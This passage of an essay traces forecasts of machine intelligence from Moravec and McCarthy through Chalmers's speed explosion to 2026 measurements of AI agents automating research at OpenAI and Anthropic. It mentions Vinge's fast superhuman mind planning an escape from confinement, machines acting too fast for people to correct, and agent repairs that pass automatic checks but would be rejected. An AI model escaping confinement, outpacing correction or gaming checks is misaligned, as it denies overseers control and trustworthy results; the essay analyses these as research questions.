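| Bostrom, 1997, lower figure | 10¹⁴ operations a second | Doubling every 12 to 18 months | 2004–2008, in the best supercomputers |
| Bostrom, 1997, upper figure | 10¹⁷ operations a second | Doubling every 12 to 18 months | 2015–2024, in the best supercomputers |
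| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations a second | Doubling every 12 months at the latest rate | 2020s, for $1,000 |

Bostrom's first hardware forecast was right. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for a brain, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. This was consistent with his earlier statements that superintelligence also needed software and that researchers in the field might wait up to ten years longer for machines that fast. He had made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012. In 2008 he added that he had only been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50 per cent likely.

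Experts still disagreed widely about how much computing power a brain has. In *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single nerve cells do far more than generally believed, which could mean computers were ten billion times less powerful than the brain. The two minorities differed by a factor of ten million, or about 35 years of progress at one doubling every 18 months.

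### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, doubted the whole approach. He wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976) that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. By Moravec's account, McCarthy used to joke that this would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

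Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions were known for most problems in artificial intelligence and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false". If Moravec had a method for vision that was merely too slow, McCarthy argued, he could run it slowly. By Moravec's own estimates, the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, and a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform each one. Analyzing one picture completely would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need less than nine hours. McCarthy concluded that Moravec should have been able to show a computer that understood a picture, however slowly.

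This is a strong argument, because a correct program gives the same answer on a slow machine as on a fast one. But speed affects how quickly researchers can find a correct program. Someone who waits 44 hours for each result can run only about 200 tests a year. Moravec complained in 1978 that many critical experiments were impossible because computers were too small and slow. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" a millionfold increase in processing power.

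In 2000 Moravec answered the general objection that machines lacked only the right ideas. He found this plausible for reasoning but "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of possible interpretations of it. He described a trade-off between computing power and ingenuity. Simulating every nerve cell would take a great deal of power, but researchers would need only a wiring diagram and good models of the cells. Imitating small groups of cells would take less power but would need an efficient program for each kind of group. A program that captured intelligence much more abstractly might run on existing computers, but might take world-class geniuses lifetimes to devise.

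If he was right about this trade-off, there is no single amount of computing power at which machines can match people. His figure of 100 trillion operations a second applied to one level of detail. McCarthy was hoping for a program at a more abstract level, for which the hardware might already be good enough.

The record up to then did not settle the disagreement. Moravec pointed out that after thirty years with hardly any increase in computing power, researchers got much faster machines in the 1990s, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Bostrom went further and said that weak hardware was the known cause of the earlier stagnation. But programmers' methods had improved in the same years, and Moravec himself noted that the newer programs learned from examples instead of relying on rules written by hand. The lack of a breakthrough after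 Blue Gene/L fits McCarthy's view that researchers still needed new ideas.

McCarthy did not change his mind. In the *Basic Questions* section of *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". His view seems hard to disprove, because any failure could mean that nobody had found the right program yet. It also implied no date, so anyone who wanted one had to use trends in hardware, which McCarthy thought was already fast enough.

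### A dog that thinks very fast

Vinge relied on hardware trends when he predicted that machines more intelligent than humans would appear between 2005 and 2030. He expected them to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, because writing the software would take many false starts. But he did not think such machines would simply be fast versions of people.

Vinge called a mind that resembles a human one but runs faster "weakly superhuman". Even this kind of mind could be hard to confine, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years to plan an escape while little time passed for them. "Strong superhumanity" would need more than speed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed,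 those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) used the same example against people who expect faster processors to bring superhuman intelligence. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He accepted that faster computers had helped artificial intelligence programs learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he thought it far from clear that a higher clock speed could replace them. He still expected superhuman artificial intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but not the runaway growth that Good had predicted.

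The dog argument also applies to total operation rate. Moravec put a chimpanzee's brain at a third of the size of a human one. By his method of scaling by volume, a chimpanzee's brain running four times as fast would perform more operations a second than a person's, but few people would expect it to be able to do algebra. An elephant's brain is about five times the size of a human's, so it would exceed the human rate without being sped up. Moravec was willing to accept something like this conclusion, and suggested in 1976 that modern humans were probably not the most intelligent individual animals on the planet. McCarthy replied that they probably were.

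Running a dog's brain faster leaves its structure unchanged, while a programmer with a faster computer can use the extra power to run a larger program or one that learns from more examples. The argument shows that speed alone is not enough, but extra computing power may still help someone who can change the program.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

The philosopher David Chalmers made the same distinction for self-improving machines in *The Singularity* (2010). He contrasted Good's intelligence explosion with a speed explosion, in which each generation only thinks faster. He treated intelligence and speed as separate, so a machine that only becomes faster has not become more intelligent. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

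Chalmers traced the idea of a speed explosion to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, and quoted a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of their machines. Once machines with human-level intelligence do the designing, they also run on the faster computers. The next doubling still takes them two years as they experience it, but only one year by the calendar. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

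2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never goes past four years, because each step covers exactly half of the time that remains.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Time left until the four-year limit | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10 | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
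| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | About 1 million times |

The designers would become a million times faster two minutes before the end of the fourth year, but no more intelligent. Chalmers then combined the speed and intelligence explosions by supposing that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After 20 generations, the machines would be a million times faster but only 6.7 times more intelligent, if anyone could measure intelligence on such a scale. With no physical limits, both speed and intelligence would pass any level within the four years.

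Physical limits would stop the series, as Chalmers acknowledged. Long before that, work that does not speed up with the designers would slow it. If each new generation also needed six months in a chip factory, the 20 doublings would take 14 years instead of four, and no doubling could take less than six months. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument.

Chalmers thought hardware trends were not a good guide to when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive, because the main obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance that it would arrive before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

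### What a faster society would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what a speed explosion would be like for those inside it. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If engineers gave the computer more power and used it to run the whole simulation faster, the inhabitants would notice no change, because their surroundings would speed up as much as their thoughts. They could find out only by looking at the world outside, which would seem to have slowed down.

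At a million times normal speed, a century of the society's history would pass in 53 minutes outside. If an outsider took a minute to answer a question, the inhabitants would wait almost two of their years for the answer. People outside would soon be unable to follow events, even though no inhabitant had become more intelligent. Wiener had made a similar point in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to correct.

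The result is different if only some things speed up. A program that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think before each decision, which should improve its choices. But it receives less new information for each hour of thought, which may limit how much it can work out. If the surroundings speed up instead, the program gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

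Some tasks also have a best possible level of performance. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot improve, however fast it runs. Hutter observed that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, but not simply because they are faster. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that does not directly mention speed.

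Hutter did not think that speed and intelligence could be separated completely, however. Many programs give better answers with more computing power, as chess programs do when they search further ahead. Chalmers's rule that speed alone does not count as intelligence works for a machine that produces the same answers sooner. It is harder to apply when a program has a fixed time to answer, because a faster computer may let it find a better answer. Hutter wrote that for realistic learning problems, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best solution, however much power they have.

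## Learning machines and measured self-improvement, 2012–2026

Extra computing power helped most when researchers used it for machine learning. Nobody can write down the steps for some tasks, such as recognising a face. A learning program works out those steps from examples, which takes an enormous number of operations.

### The photograph contest of 2012

From 2010 computer scientists competed each year to write the program that best labelled photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an artificial neural network, now called AlexNet, with 60 million connection strengths. Each program chose five labels for each picture from 1,000 categories. All five of AlexNet's labels were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

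To train the network, the Toronto group gave it a labelled photograph and compared its answer with the label. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculated, for each of the 60 million connection strengths, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the answer less wrong, and the program changed each one slightly in that direction. The program went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times.

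Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s. The Toronto group also had a huge collection of labelled photographs and two graphics cards, which hold chips designed for video games that do many sums at once. With these, training took five or six days. We can estimate the training compute, the total number of operations used to set the connection strengths. The network needed about 1.4 billion operations to label a picture, and about twice as many again to adjust its strengths afterwards:

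1,200,000 pictures × 90 passes × 4.2 billion operations ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷

At a million instructions a second, the speed that most artificial intelligence researchers had until 1990, this training would have taken about 14,000 years. With enough memory, the same computer could have used the finished network to label a picture in 23 minutes. McCarthy was right in 1976 that a slow machine can run a good vision program slowly. But he expected people to devise the program, and the one that worked was produced by training that no computer of the 1970s could have finished.

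Faster individual switches contributed little to later progress. Each of the Toronto graphics cards ran at 1.5 billion pulses a second and performed about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's B200, a chip that data centres began using around 2025, runs at just under two billion pulses a second and performs about 2.25 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The pulse rate rose by about a quarter, while the operation rate rose about 1,400-fold. Some of that gain comes from using shorter numbers, but most comes from doing more operations at once.

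### What a million times more training bought

By 2020 researchers could predict how much a language model would gain from more training. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 0.69.

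Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the network, the amount of text and the training compute. When the other two were not holding the model back, the relation to compute was roughly:

loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a million times the compute multiplies it by 0.5. The loss falls slowly but predictably, so a company could use cheap models to estimate the loss of a very expensive one before paying for it. The company could not use the law to predict what the model would be able to do.

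In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that companies had been spending their compute badly, on networks that were too large for the text they learned from. They trained a smaller network called Chinchilla on much more text than DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Multiplying the number of connection strengths by the number of word pieces, and then by six, gives an approximate training compute for each:

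| Model | Connection strengths | Training text, in word pieces | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, although it was a quarter of the size and had used almost the same amount of compute.

### A chip as fast as a brain

Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counted signals at synapses. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After comparing several methods, he thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and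 saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. His estimate assumed the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

By that central estimate, a single B200 is about twice as fast as a brain. Suppose an engineer loads the same language model, small enough to fit on one chip, onto two B200s, with trained connection strengths on one and random ones on the other. Both chips do the same kinds of sums at the same rate, so they are identical by any measure of speed, but only the trained model produces answers rather than gibberish.

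Companies seldom publish the training compute of their best models, but a rough outside figure for the largest ones of early 2026 is 10²⁷ operations, two billion times as many as AlexNet. For a single B200 that comes to:

10²⁷ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 14,000 years

This is about as long as a computer of the 1980s would have needed to train AlexNet. A company with 100,000 of the chips, running at 40 per cent of top speed, could finish in a little over four months. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, a thousandth of the number needed to train the model. The comparison slightly favours the brain, because evolution had shaped it long before the thirty years began.

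### Computing power against data and ideas

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, thought that computing power had mattered most. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) he described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the problem into a program, which helps at first. But as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually do much better. Sutton's argument is about which methods to choose and does not endorse the speed criterion, because a faster computer does not help a method that cannot use the extra operations.

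In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from the whole web and using trained programs to pick out the useful parts.

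Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 and better model design by a factor of 3.7, or about 44 together. Over roughly the same period, the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of about 3,000, from 3.1 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to around 10²⁷. These figures support Sutton, but the experiment used models far smaller than commercial ones. Patel and Han think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, since without them training tends to break down or run out of memory.

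It is hard to divide the credit for progress since 2012 between new ideas and computing power, because most of it needed both. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a network that uses only some of its parts at a time is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone testing the idea on a small computer would conclude that it was hardly worth having.

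### Good's design guesses, sixty years on

Good did not foresee most of these methods, but the general design in his 1965 paper has held up well.

| Good's guess | Leading AI systems of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A vast number of components working at once | Right. One chip does about a million operations per pulse, and training uses many thousands of chips |
| An artificial neural network | Right, although it exists as numbers in memory. Nobody built his units with tiny radios |
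| Learning by reinforcement | Partly right |
| Fluency in ordinary language | Right |
| Senses and artificial limbs to make training easier | Language models learned to converse without them |
| An ordinary computer and a large information store alongside the network | Right. Models run programs and look things up |
| Most of the difficulty lies in reaching an ape's intelligence | Wrong about the order |

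Each connection in Good's network responded only to what happened nearby, whereas backpropagation uses the error in the final answer to calculate a separate adjustment for every connection. After a model has learned to predict text, companies use reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. This is closer to the rewards and punishments Good had in mind.

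Good also expected people to raise the machine like a child, but Chinchilla's training text was almost 10,000 times as long as everything a child hears in twenty years (fewer than 150 million words, at 20,000 a day). Language models learned to write essays before engineers could build a robot that moves around as skillfully as an ape, so the machine did not have to pass through the lower stages of Good's ladder first. He was right, though, that its designers would not need to solve the philosophical problems of meaning.

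### How much of the research AI does

Good's explosion requires machines that help design better machines. By 2026 the leading AI companies were measuring how much their systems did this. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

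A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often AI agents finished the tasks that researchers had given them. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these estimates of success without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
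|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

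A success rate for delegated tasks also leaves out the work researchers did themselves. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind one new model, GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights about training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

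Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while a person supervised.

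That figure weights each task by the time a person would spend on it, so ten hours of routine repairs count ten times as much as one hour spent coming up with the idea that improves the next model. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so outsiders have good reason to want it checked.

### Whether the research goes faster

A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and still improve its models no faster than before, so METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, looked for a change in the pace of improvement. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

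METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a summary by Globaia, the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which on the simplest reading is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

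Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. There was also no control group, such as a team of equally good researchers working without AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have been the reason. That speedup probably came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

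METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the two accounts overlap. A new training method, however, should speed up progress once and then leave it at a steady rate, while a feedback loop should keep speeding it up. nostalgebraist saw a roughly straight line after Anthropic's change, but the period was so short that this is little evidence either way.

The measurements inside companies are also hard to convert into a rate of progress. An essay from Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, discusses a reported fourfold gain from one of Anthropic's models. Researchers who work four times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast, and thinks that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would say about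 8. Anthropic's own statement implies about 40. If progress grows as a fixed power of staff speed, which is our simplification, the difference is considerable:

| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Progress when staff work four times as fast |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 40 times | 1.3 times |

OpenAI's September report also describes a bottleneck in which, as agents take over the easy tasks, those hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and limit the whole process. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than ever before, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

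### The sudden fall in loss

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave outsiders another way to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore published the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.)

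Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) presented METR's analysis of the figures. They cover 13 models and measure loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model gave to the right next piece of code rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

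This could be the start of Good's feedback, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its founders had described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. A backlog of human work arriving together would produce the same bend in the graph. The evidence for the bend is also limited to less than a year of models and one small sample of code.

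Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, which can be a great deal. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models that anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved over time, about half as fast as the best of them.

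Kaplan, who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch at OpenAI, where loss broke with its earlier trend but two capability indexes did not, and adds that METR so far had only a hypothesis about why.

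### A sceptic's case, a year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published at the end of November, El Louadi (2025) argued that Good's explosion was still a theoretical possibility after sixty years. No system had improved itself for more than a cycle or two before levelling off, and every major design advance had come from people. Progress followed smooth scaling laws and was getting more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion since 2020, while the annual gain on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

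El Louadi's claim that there was no bend has held up worst. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, before he wrote his paper. OpenAI's loss figures then bent sharply in 2026. His chart could not have shown a bend in loss anyway, because its "observed" line is calculated from the growth in training compute using the 2020 scaling law. It would have been smooth whatever the models' actual losses were.

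The exam scores are also weak evidence, because once a model gets nearly nine questions in ten right, even a much better successor can score only a little higher. And if OpenAI's researchers are right about GPT-6.2 Astra, people no longer supply all the important ideas.

El Louadi's main point still stands. According to Globaia's summary of METR's account, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, likewise describes AI that speeds up AI development but has not reached full self-improvement. El Louadi was also right that spending had kept rising, but that alone cannot show whether feedback has begun, because a company whose agents do useful research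 has good reason to buy more computing power for them.

### Measuring the work itself

Some of the companies' figures have the same weakness as the speed criterion. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI daily. These figures measure how busy the agents were, as additions per second did for computers in 1960, so they count work on bad ideas as well as good ones.

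Success rates are better because an agent has to do the work to get credit, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose and how they judge success. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, include a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which AI agents repair software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic checks. A review on emptysqua.re similarly criticizes METR's own tests, because real software work is messy and often has no external check on whether the answer is right.

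The choice of tasks can determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for.

Staff surveys are not a reliable alternative. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and judged that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and because people answer such questions poorly. Good tests also become less useful as AI systems approach the maximum score. Anthropic's June article reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in one test to nearly all of them in fifteen months. METR found that one model could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest it could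 measure without creating new tasks. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Some forecasters now try to predict when AI will take over AI research, rather than when computers will match a brain, as Moravec did. A February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a simple model by Thomas Kwa, based on the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's model predicts that AI research and development will be 99 per cent automated in about 2032.

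A date of this kind is much closer to what Good predicted than any comparison of transistors with nerve cells, but it depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is still disputed. If most of a speed-up came from a training method that a company can adopt only once, there is less reason to expect another.
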